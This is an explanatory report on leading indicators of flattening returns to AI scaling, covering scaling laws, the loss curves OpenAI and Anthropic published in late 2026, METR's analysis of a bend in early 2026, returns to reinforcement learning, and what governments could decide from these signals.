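# Leading indicators that returns to AI scaling are flattening, and how governments could act on them

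## What flattening returns to scaling would mean

Scaling means improving an AI model by putting more computation, data and money into it. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) have relied on it for years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers named by more than 30 countries and international organisations, estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. It puts the computing cost of one frontier run at about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

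The returns to scaling are how much a model improves when those inputs are multiplied by a given factor. Returns flatten when the improvement falls below what the established trend predicts. As of December 2026, most measures suggest the opposite is happening. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the prediction error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Officials still need a way to recognise when scaling stops working, because many government plans assume that it will continue to work. Recognising this is difficult partly because people use "flattening", "plateau" and "wall" for at least four different events, one of which happens all the time.

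### Training a model and measuring its error

Developing a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model learns to predict each token from those before it. A run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

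Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, which makes good answers more likely. RL suits mathematics and code especially well because a program can check the results. Inference is the use of the finished model, and inference compute is the computation the model uses to answer. Reasoning models use a lot of it because they write out intermediate steps before answering. A developer can add computation at any of these stages, and returns may flatten at one but not at the others.

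The standard measure for pretraining is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and its loss on the next token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Averaging this over every token in a long test text gives the model's loss. A probability of 50% for the right token gives a loss of 0.69, 5% gives 3.00, and 100% gives 0, so lower is better. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Its exponential, the perplexity, is about 20 for a loss of 3, which means the model is on average about as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Raschka adds that the loss measures next-token prediction and not success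 at tasks, so it does not directly show whether the model can, for example, repair a program.

### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of models on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The smallest had under a thousand parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest had 1.5 billion. Loss fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increased the parameters, the data or the computation, provided that neither of the other two was holding the model back. Later researchers added a floor to the formula. With C for computation, the usual form is now:

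L(C) = Lmin + a·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with computation C, and Lmin is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The constant a sets the size of the part of the loss that training can remove, and the exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks as C grows.

The floor exists because text is not fully predictable. After "I really like", even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over "chocolate", "jazz" and many other words. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) identifies the floor with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability of the language itself, which no model can remove, however large.

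The formula summarises experiments and is not guaranteed to hold. Bengio and colleagues report that it has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that it may break down beyond the range developers have tried. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a "local empirical model" because its slope can differ across ranges of model size and data.

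Because α is small, cutting the loss takes very large increases in computation. Kaplan and colleagues measured an α of about 0.05 for computation, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) gives 0.05 to 0.10 as the typical range. If α is 0.1 and we ignore the floor, halving the loss requires multiplying C by 2^10, or 1,024, since 1,024^(−0.1) = 1/2. With α = 0.05 the factor is 2^20, about a million. The 2020 graphs are consistent with this. According to Forethought's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), they show that reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a millionfold increase in computation. Each doubling of the model or the dataset takes only a few percent off the loss, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

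To illustrate the shrinking gains, suppose a developer starts with a model whose loss is 3.00 and repeatedly multiplies the computation by ten. In one version, the loss has no floor and α = 0.1, and in the other, the floor is 1.00 and α = 0.15. The numbers are invented, but both versions follow the law exactly, apart from rounding to two decimal places.

| Computation (start = 1) | Loss, no floor | Gain from latest tenfold step | Loss, floor of 1.00 | Gain from latest tenfold step |
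|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | – | 3.00 | – |
| 10 | 2.38 | 0.62 | 2.42 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1.89 | 0.49 | 2.00 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.39 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.19 | 0.31 | 1.50 | 0.21 |

Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by less than the one before it, from the beginning, whether or not the loss has a floor. Halving the original loss takes about 1,000 times the computation without a floor and about 10,000 times with one. With the floor, no amount of computation can bring the loss below 1.00.

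The floor also makes it harder to tell when a scaling law is failing. Researchers usually plot loss against computation with both axes logarithmic. A power law without a floor is a straight line on such a plot, but one with a floor is curved, so a bend alone doesn't show that the law has failed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refit six models from the openly published Pythia series and got exponents that differed by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the fit included the floor. To tell an expected bend from an unexpected one, an analyst needs a very good estimate of the floor, and often cannot get one without first fitting the whole curve.

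Succi and colleagues conclude from these exponents that ever larger models are an unsustainable use of energy, with or without a floor. Their arithmetic is sound, but developers do not pursue lower loss for its own sake, and the formula leaves out the value of a small reduction. By Forethought's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much again. On Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a seventyfold increase cuts the loss by only about a fifth, yet users could plainly see a large improvement at each step.

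The formula also leaves out time. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the computation in the formula from the chips, power and time that deliver it, and argues that scaling remains feasible only if efficiency keeps doubling. Forethought, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, put growth in raw training computation at four times a year and the gain from better algorithms at a further three times, which together make effective computation grow about twelvefold a year. At that rate, the return on each unit of computation can fall steadily while the loss still drops on schedule each year. Conversely, if companies paused building larger data centres, progress would slow even though the returns had not changed. The horizontal axis of a chart therefore matters, which is why Raschka would have liked OpenAI's recent chart to plot loss against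 training computation instead of release date.

### Four events that go by the name of flattening

In November 2024, as news reports described a plateau at several AI companies, the economist Scott Sumner wrote on Econlib, an economics website, that language models faced severe diminishing returns to data. Sumner reasoned that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks will not know ten times as much economics after a hundred more. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in the comments that this was true but not new: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the decline in detail and designed their models around it. Gwern argued that only a result below the known power law would be news. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, also by Gwern, makes the same point.

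The normal bend of the power law is the least informative thing that people call flattening. Suppose the developer in the table, working with a floor of 1.00, announces that its latest tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 0.29, after the previous one cut it by 0.41. A newspaper could truthfully report that the gains had shrunk by more than a quarter, even though the results would be exactly what the developer expected.

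Suppose the same run ends at a loss of 1.85, when the formula gives 1.71. This is real flattening in loss, since the developer has used 1,000 units of computation to reach a loss that normally takes about 300. A fault in the run or a mismatch between the model and its data could explain it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, when a model is too small for its data, extra text mostly repeats what the model cannot fully represent, and when a model is too large, its parameters are left undertrained. The developer can correct these problems in the next run, unless the mismatch arose because good text had run out. One disappointing run is therefore weak evidence that returns are flattening, but several in a row at different companies would be hard to explain this way.

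Capability can also stall while the loss falls as planned. A model could reach the planned loss of 1.71 and still complete no more software tasks, and solve no more physics problems, than its predecessor. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the new model may have become better at predicting sports results and legal boilerplate but not at engineering. The stall may also be temporary, since some abilities arrive suddenly. Bengio and colleagues mention the addition of large numbers, at which models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step.

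The two measures have diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, credits the company's progress in that period almost entirely to later training and reasoning. Meanwhile, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. An official who tracked only the loss would have reported a plateau while capabilities were improving faster.

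Finally, income can stay flat while capability rises. For example, a company's new model might finish day-long jobs that the old one could not, but cost ten times as much to run. If customers find the old model good enough, few will switch, and the new model will never earn back its cost. Something like this may already have happened with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI withdrew although its technical gains were consistent with the scaling laws. Bengio and colleagues take the case as a sign that more scaling does not always bring a proportional increase in economic value. Forethought raises the opposite possibility, that income could grow much faster than any technical measure of quality. Scaling would then still be a good investment even if it reduced loss very little.

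Flat income could slow technical progress even if the exponent, the floor and the supply of data did not change. Developers pay for larger runs partly out of revenue and partly with money from investors who expect revenue. If that revenue fell short, Bengio and colleagues argue, companies might cut their spending sharply, and the fivefold annual growth in training computation would slow. Capability would then depend much more on better algorithms.

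### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it predicts, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Inside an AI company, pretraining loss can be a very early indicator. Kaplan and colleagues found that they could extrapolate the early part of a training run to roughly predict the loss of a much longer one, so a developer may notice a shortfall well before it has a product to test. Test scores lag the loss because they come once the model is finished, but they lead revenue, which comes after customers have tried the model.

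Who has access to a model's loss figures also matters. OpenAI did not publish the loss of its models from 2022 and 2023 until November 2026. By then anyone could judge those models by using them, so figures that had been an early signal inside the company came too late to be one for outsiders.

An indicator can give a false alarm, signaling a flattening that doesn't follow, or it can miss a real one. False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when the indicator is fairly good. Suppose real flattening begins in one year out of ten, and an indicator signals it in 80% of those years and in 20% of the others. Over a century it would give, on average, 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so any given alarm has less than a one in three chance of being real. Making the indicator less sensitive removes some false alarms but adds misses. An official who mistook the normal bend of the power law for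 a signal would get far more false alarms, one at almost every new model.

Bengio and colleagues call a similar problem with AI risks the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A government that wants to fix a trigger in advance (an indicator value at which it will take a stated policy step) has to decide which error it is more willing to risk, and the answer will differ by policy.

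### Decisions that depend on the answer

Bengio and colleagues, working with the OECD, think AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate up to 2030. They compare a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

Bengio and colleagues project that a single training run may need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Planners have to decide how much power supply and data centre capacity to build for such runs, but if returns flatten, demand could fall away before the new plants and lines are finished. Export controls on advanced chips hold a rival back only to the extent that more computation still produces better models, so flattening returns would weaken the case for the controls. Safety rules that apply above a set amount of training computation rely on computation tracking capability, so they could miss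 dangerous models if pretraining flattened and the gains moved to inference. The value of the equipment in publicly funded national computing centres depends on whether the next, larger model will be enough of an improvement for anyone to want it.

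## Loss curves from the laboratories

Until November 2026, people outside the large AI companies had to guess whether pretraining was still producing gains. Then OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures within two weeks of each other. OpenAI's series starts with GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's with Claude 1, and each ends with an unreleased model. Loss falls in both series, and it seems to fall faster in 2026. OpenAI's series also contains a long plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which is the best example so far of how a flat loss curve can mislead.

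### The figures

On 22 November, Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI base models, which are models after pretraining but before any reinforcement learning. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training.

| OpenAI model | Date | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
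| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The last column is the exponential of minus the loss. Because the loss averages logarithms, this is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, and a few badly missed tokens lower it a lot. Code is repetitive, so these numbers are much higher than a model would get on a novel. The improvement from 40% to 47% in more than three and a half years matters more than its size may suggest, because it applies to every token, and a model writing a program of a few thousand tokens can go wrong at each one.

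Pachocki prefers to describe a language model as a compressor, and it can literally be used as one. By Shannon's source-coding theorem, a model that gives a token probability p can store that token in −log₂ p bits. GPT-4's loss is about 1.3 bits per token and GPT-6.2 Astra's is about 1.1, so the newer model could compress the same code into a file roughly 16% smaller.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) printed the curve's values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), along with many of the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

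| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
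| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The table shows roughly how far ahead of the public an insider can see. Anthropic had a model at 0.238 in August, before it had released anything at that level. By November it had one at 0.225, while its best product was at 0.237.

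Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about whether governments or companies should limit AI by its loss, but both value loss as a forecasting tool. According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki values it because it covers a broad range of abilities in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, can give warning of abilities nobody has yet tested for, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan writes that Anthropic can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) had already described the commercial use, in which predictable scaling lets a developer estimate what a very expensive run will return before paying for it.

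Outsiders have these numbers only because two companies chose to release them. Pachocki admits that publication shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but says the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. A company whose loss curve had flattened would have an extra reason not to publish it.

### Why the two scales do not match

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's curves can be compared. Comparing the values directly would give Claude 1, from March 2023, less than half the loss of OpenAI's best model of November 2026, which would absurdly imply that Anthropic was years ahead from its first product.

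Loss depends partly on the data, because some text is easier to predict. Routine configuration code has a much lower loss floor than poetry, and OpenAI's codebase has a house style that a model can pick up within a few lines.

Loss is measured per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a file of code, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 910. If the first model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, its loss is 910/1,000 = 0.91. If the second model's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and needs only 950 tokens, its loss is 910/950 = 0.96. Although the models predict the file equally well, the second model's loss is 0.05 higher, which is more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to the use of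 loss in regulation because models of identical capacity have different losses when their tokenizers, vocabularies or test data differ.

Analysts can remove the tokenizer's effect by dividing the total loss by a count that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. A shared test set would solve the data problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build one for all the leading companies.

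A harder problem would remain, which is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses. If that floor is 0.6 for a given body of code, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a third of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.2, the same fall removes only a seventh. So equal drops on one chart may not represent equal progress, and neither may equal percentage drops on two companies' charts.

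Loss can also rise for reasons unrelated to a model's quality. Larsen and colleagues give the example of training models to predict several tokens at once, and Kaplan gives the example of changing how the learning rate is adjusted at the end of a run. Either could raise the next-token loss without making the finished product worse. A company could make such changes on purpose to get under a limit, but an innocent change could also give outside observers a false alarm.

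### The bend in early 2026

Cotra and Denain, who work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted OpenAI's points with two straight segments joined at a bend. Their fit puts the bend in February 2026. If t is the time in years since then, and L₀ is the loss at the bend, the fitted line is

loss = L₀ − 0.022·t before the bend,

loss = L₀ − 0.156·t after it.

The second slope is 7.1 times the first.

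If loss had kept falling at the old pace of 0.022 a year after GPT-4, it would have gone from 0.91 to 0.83 in the roughly 3.7 years to November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, a level OpenAI would have reached at the end of 2029 at the old pace.

The answer depends somewhat on the starting point. If GPT-6.2 Astra lies on the fitted line, L₀ is about 0.88, and continuing from there at the old slope gives about 0.86 for November 2026, which makes the surprise larger. GPT-4 was better than the fitted line for its date, so extrapolating from it is more cautious.

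The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. The steep segment covers nine months and a handful of models, and the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and a date from about a dozen points. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, the acceleration ranges from about four to ten times, depending on the fitting method. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. Including it would have steepened the second segment further and mixed an unreleased model with models dated by their release.

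The same choice affects how sharply Anthropic's curve appears to bend. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by 0.063 in 37 months, or 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, the best released model, it fell by another 0.013. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, which makes the pace about 0.031 a year, roughly 50% faster than before. Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is from November, which would make the pace only 0.022. If the series ends with November's internal model, the pace is about 0.043 a year, roughly double the old one. These are slopes between end points, not fits, so they are crude, but they agree with METR's reading. Techkoll reports that METR sees an apparent acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. It is less distinct than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat beforehand while Anthropic's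 kept falling.

A straight line is also a poor standard for judging future losses. If OpenAI's loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach zero in the autumn of 2031, which is impossible because the loss has a floor above zero. The decline must slow at some point even if every run goes to plan, so an official who treated METR's second slope as the established trend would be certain to see a "flattening" within a few years. The right comparison is with the loss that the scaling law predicts for the computation used.

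Neither company has published the data needed for that comparison. Both curves plot loss against time, so they mix the effects of better algorithms and data with those of more computation. At Anthropic, computation seems to have been the smaller part. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan added that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, although experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning would still take a great deal of computation. If algorithms improved fast enough, returns to larger training runs could be falling without outsiders being able to see it in a curve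 like Anthropic's.

### A plateau in loss and a rise in capability

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is a natural experiment on how well loss tracks capability. Kaplan used it as evidence against relying on loss alone, and set these four models side by side:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

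From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002 and the capability score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 or o3, but scored 12 points below o3. The ranking by loss differed from the ranking by capability because o1 and o3 had a great deal of reinforcement learning, and developers measure a base model's loss before that training.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet are all at 0.279, and their AECI scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Comparisons within each company are safer than comparisons between them. Anthropic tested Claude at its best internal settings and OpenAI's models at the settings available to the public, so Claude and GPT scores on AECI are not strictly comparable.

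OpenAI's loss dropped by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, about two years apart. This was a misleading indicator of capability, which kept improving, but it correctly showed that the base models under OpenAI's main products had stopped getting better at prediction. Larger pretraining runs still helped, though. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, reached a loss of 0.876 in the middle of the plateau.

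A rough calculation with the scaling law supports the same conclusion. Suppose OpenAI had multiplied pretraining computation fivefold a year for the two years after GPT-4, or 25 times in total, in line with the growth in the largest training runs. With an exponent of 0.05, loss would have fallen from 0.91 to about 0.77 if there were no floor, or to about 0.86 with a floor of 0.6. The exponent comes from experiments in 2020 on different text, so neither figure is very reliable, but both are well below o3's 0.902. Either the law had broken down or OpenAI had not built its main models on that scale, and GPT-4.5 makes the second far more likely.

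A flat loss curve can mean that a developer has put its effort elsewhere. An observer cannot distinguish this from a real fall in returns without knowing how much computation went into each base model, and the companies do not publish that figure.

Large-scale reinforcement learning was new in the years Kaplan's examples come from, so they may overstate how weakly loss and capability are usually related. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the usual relationship from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Because the weights were available, Ivanov measured the models' loss directly, on a scale that does not depend on the tokenizer, using only text written after all the models' training data ended. A linear formula that predicted each model's score on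 the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

In that formula, the score rises by 6.9 points a year when loss stays the same (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the period, so about half of the progress (52%) came with no improvement in the base model's prediction, and the rest accompanied lower loss. Ivanov doubts that the ratio carries over neatly to closed frontier models. Still, it shows why a stall in loss would slow capability gains without ending them.

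Loss and AECI score appear to track each other more closely among the Claude models of 2026 than among the Sonnets of 2024. As Anthropic's loss figures fall from 0.250 to 0.225, the score rises by 16.4 points in total. The only step where it drops is August's internal model, which had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Loss seems to be a decent guide to rank among models that one company has trained in similar ways over a few months, although reinforcement learning presumably improved over those months too, and seven models are too few to separate the two effects. Loss was a bad guide in 2024 and 2025 because the later training stage was changing quickly.

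This leaves it unclear what any particular level of loss means. The summary of Pachocki's post in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This was observed after the fact, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the axis.

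### What caused the bend

If a lasting change made OpenAI's loss begin to fall faster, the old slope no longer applies. If the cause was a single event, the curve will soon flatten again, and observers should expect this and not be alarmed.

The pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a single event, OpenAI's recovery from about two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining. In this account, researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept buying chips during those years, but no flagship base model benefited from either. The recovery came around March 2026 with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The company could then apply the accumulated research, use its idle chips and scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates five to six months between Spud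 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders usually estimate that a flagship run takes three to four months, so the schedule is feasible. gw calls this account the null hypothesis that others have to beat, without insisting that it is what happened, and faults METR for leaving it out.

There is a good case for the backlog account. It explains why loss bent sharply at OpenAI and only mildly at Anthropic, which had no comparable gap to make up. It also fits the calculation above, in which OpenAI's main models fell well short of what steady scaling would have given. On this view, the plateau and the plunge average out to one fairly ordinary trend. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.041 a year, about twice METR's first slope and a quarter of its second.

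Another possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research that produces them. The timing fits, since coding agents became much better in the months before the bend, but there is little direct evidence. Although METR had unusual access to study the question at Anthropic, it reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by those who saw it.

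Some of the public case for AI-driven research rests on capability scores, which may have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread open since 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index each sped up once, by a factor of about two, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speed-up is generally credited to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's could be the same effect arriving later. This can't explain a bend in loss, which reinforcement learning doesn't affect, but it removes one reason to think that AI was already transforming research in late 2025. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, with AI contributing, could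 come as early as 2027, which also suggests patience. AI may well have helped with the engineering in 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause of the bend.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. The test set consists entirely of code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code, so they could improve on this test faster than they improve at language in general. Raschka, who reads the curve as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, also lists finding the right share of code in the training mix as one likely source of future gains. The age of the models may also affect the curve. OpenAI scored all 13 models on its current test set, and a model from 2023 was not trained on the libraries and conventions that the codebase adopted later.

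Ivanov tested part of Ord's objection by computing loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture. The rankings agreed closely, and the 52% estimate hardly changed with the choice of text. This supports using code as a yardstick across many open models, but it does not rule out that OpenAI changed its training mix in early 2026, as an artefact there would require. Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that the shape is an artefact but grants that it could be, and notes that OpenAI concedes the test set is small. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the same models' loss on ordinary prose.

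A change of tokenizer is easier to dismiss as the cause of the bend, though it may have affected the plateau. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for the switch from the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o's, which has about twice the vocabulary. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to about 0.877 in GPT-4's units. The curve would then miss some real progress between the two models, and the plateau would be less flat than it looks. But that switch came in 2024. For a tokenizer change alone to explain the 2026 drop from about 0.88 to 0.761, OpenAI would have had to adopt one that splits the same code into about 15% more tokens, which would make every answer slower and more expensive.

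### Why capability scores did not bend too

Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index, MCI, has a break in early 2026. If base models had suddenly become much better at prediction then, capability scores might have been expected to accelerate too. The absence of a break counts in favour of Ord's suspicion, because an improvement confined to the test set would not change the trend in broad capability scores.

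On 5 December the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed another answer. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how much they gain from using extra output tokens to write out more reasoning and make more attempts before they answer. Both indices let a model use output tokens freely, so an improvement in either can raise its score. By this account, the balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Better use of tokens could have raised scores while loss was flat, and lower loss could then have produced some of the gains in 2026.

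The idea fits the table of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 very well. For 2026 it also requires gains from extra tokens to have slowed at about the time loss began to fall, and by roughly the right amount. Otherwise the scores would have bent upwards. That is a suspicious coincidence unless the two are linked. The backlog account might connect them if OpenAI moved people and chips from later training back to pretraining once pretraining was working again, but that is speculation. METR labels the note as a hypothesis and says its notes get less review than its reports.

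OpenAI's next few models should help distinguish between these accounts. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's steep slope, released models would enter that range around April 2027 and leave it in May or June. At the old slope, they would not enter it until the second half of 2029. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, has already covered nearly half the distance from GPT-6.2 Astra to that range. If the cause was a backlog, the decline in log-perplexity should slow once OpenAI has used up its stored research and spare chips, perhaps within a few models, and the slowdown would be weak evidence about the returns to further scaling. If AI is speeding up research, the decline should continue at the same pace or faster, and Anthropic's curve should steepen further.

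## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, at almost the same pretraining loss, by adding reinforcement learning after pretraining and letting the model write out much longer reasoning before it answers. Returns to either method can flatten, and a chart of pretraining loss would not show it.

### Improving a model after pretraining

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards chains of reasoning ending in an answer a program has confirmed. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large lead over GPT-4o on mathematics and science tests to the new training method, because OpenAI had not used much more training computation.

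RL also lets models make good use of longer reasoning. In an example from Ord's essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), RL improved a model's answers somewhat at the original length of reasoning, but it helped much more by enabling the model to reason productively for about 30 times as long. Ord had already argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the early gains from reasoning models came from this longer reasoning. A developer pays for a round of RL once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

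### What a tenfold increase in RL buys

The simplest measure of returns to RL is the gain in test score from ten times as much RL compute. Ord estimated this from OpenAI's published charts of scores on AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold step. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16 to 17 points per step. A later chart, covering models up to o3, shows a rise from 26% to 88% for a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, about the same rate. RL would therefore need 10,000 times the compute to raise scores as much as inference does with 100 times.

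Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how much can be concluded from Ord's ratio, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts and there are few data points. The choice of RL algorithm also matters a great deal. In one set of experiments, at much smaller scale, a better algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests. Ord's ratio is probably a fair description of OpenAI's methods in 2024 and early 2025, when RL cost so little that the company had little reason to make it efficient, but it is a poor guide to the returns to RL in late 2026.

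Academic work has tried to find a formula for RL like the one for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) and found S-shaped curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes their law as

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the model's score after RL computation C, R₀ is its starting score, and A is the score at which it levels off. Cmid is the computation needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, can reach at most 80%, and has a B of 0.5. Starting from a hundredth of Cmid, successive tenfold increases in RL computation add about 9, 16, 16, 9 and 4 percentage points.

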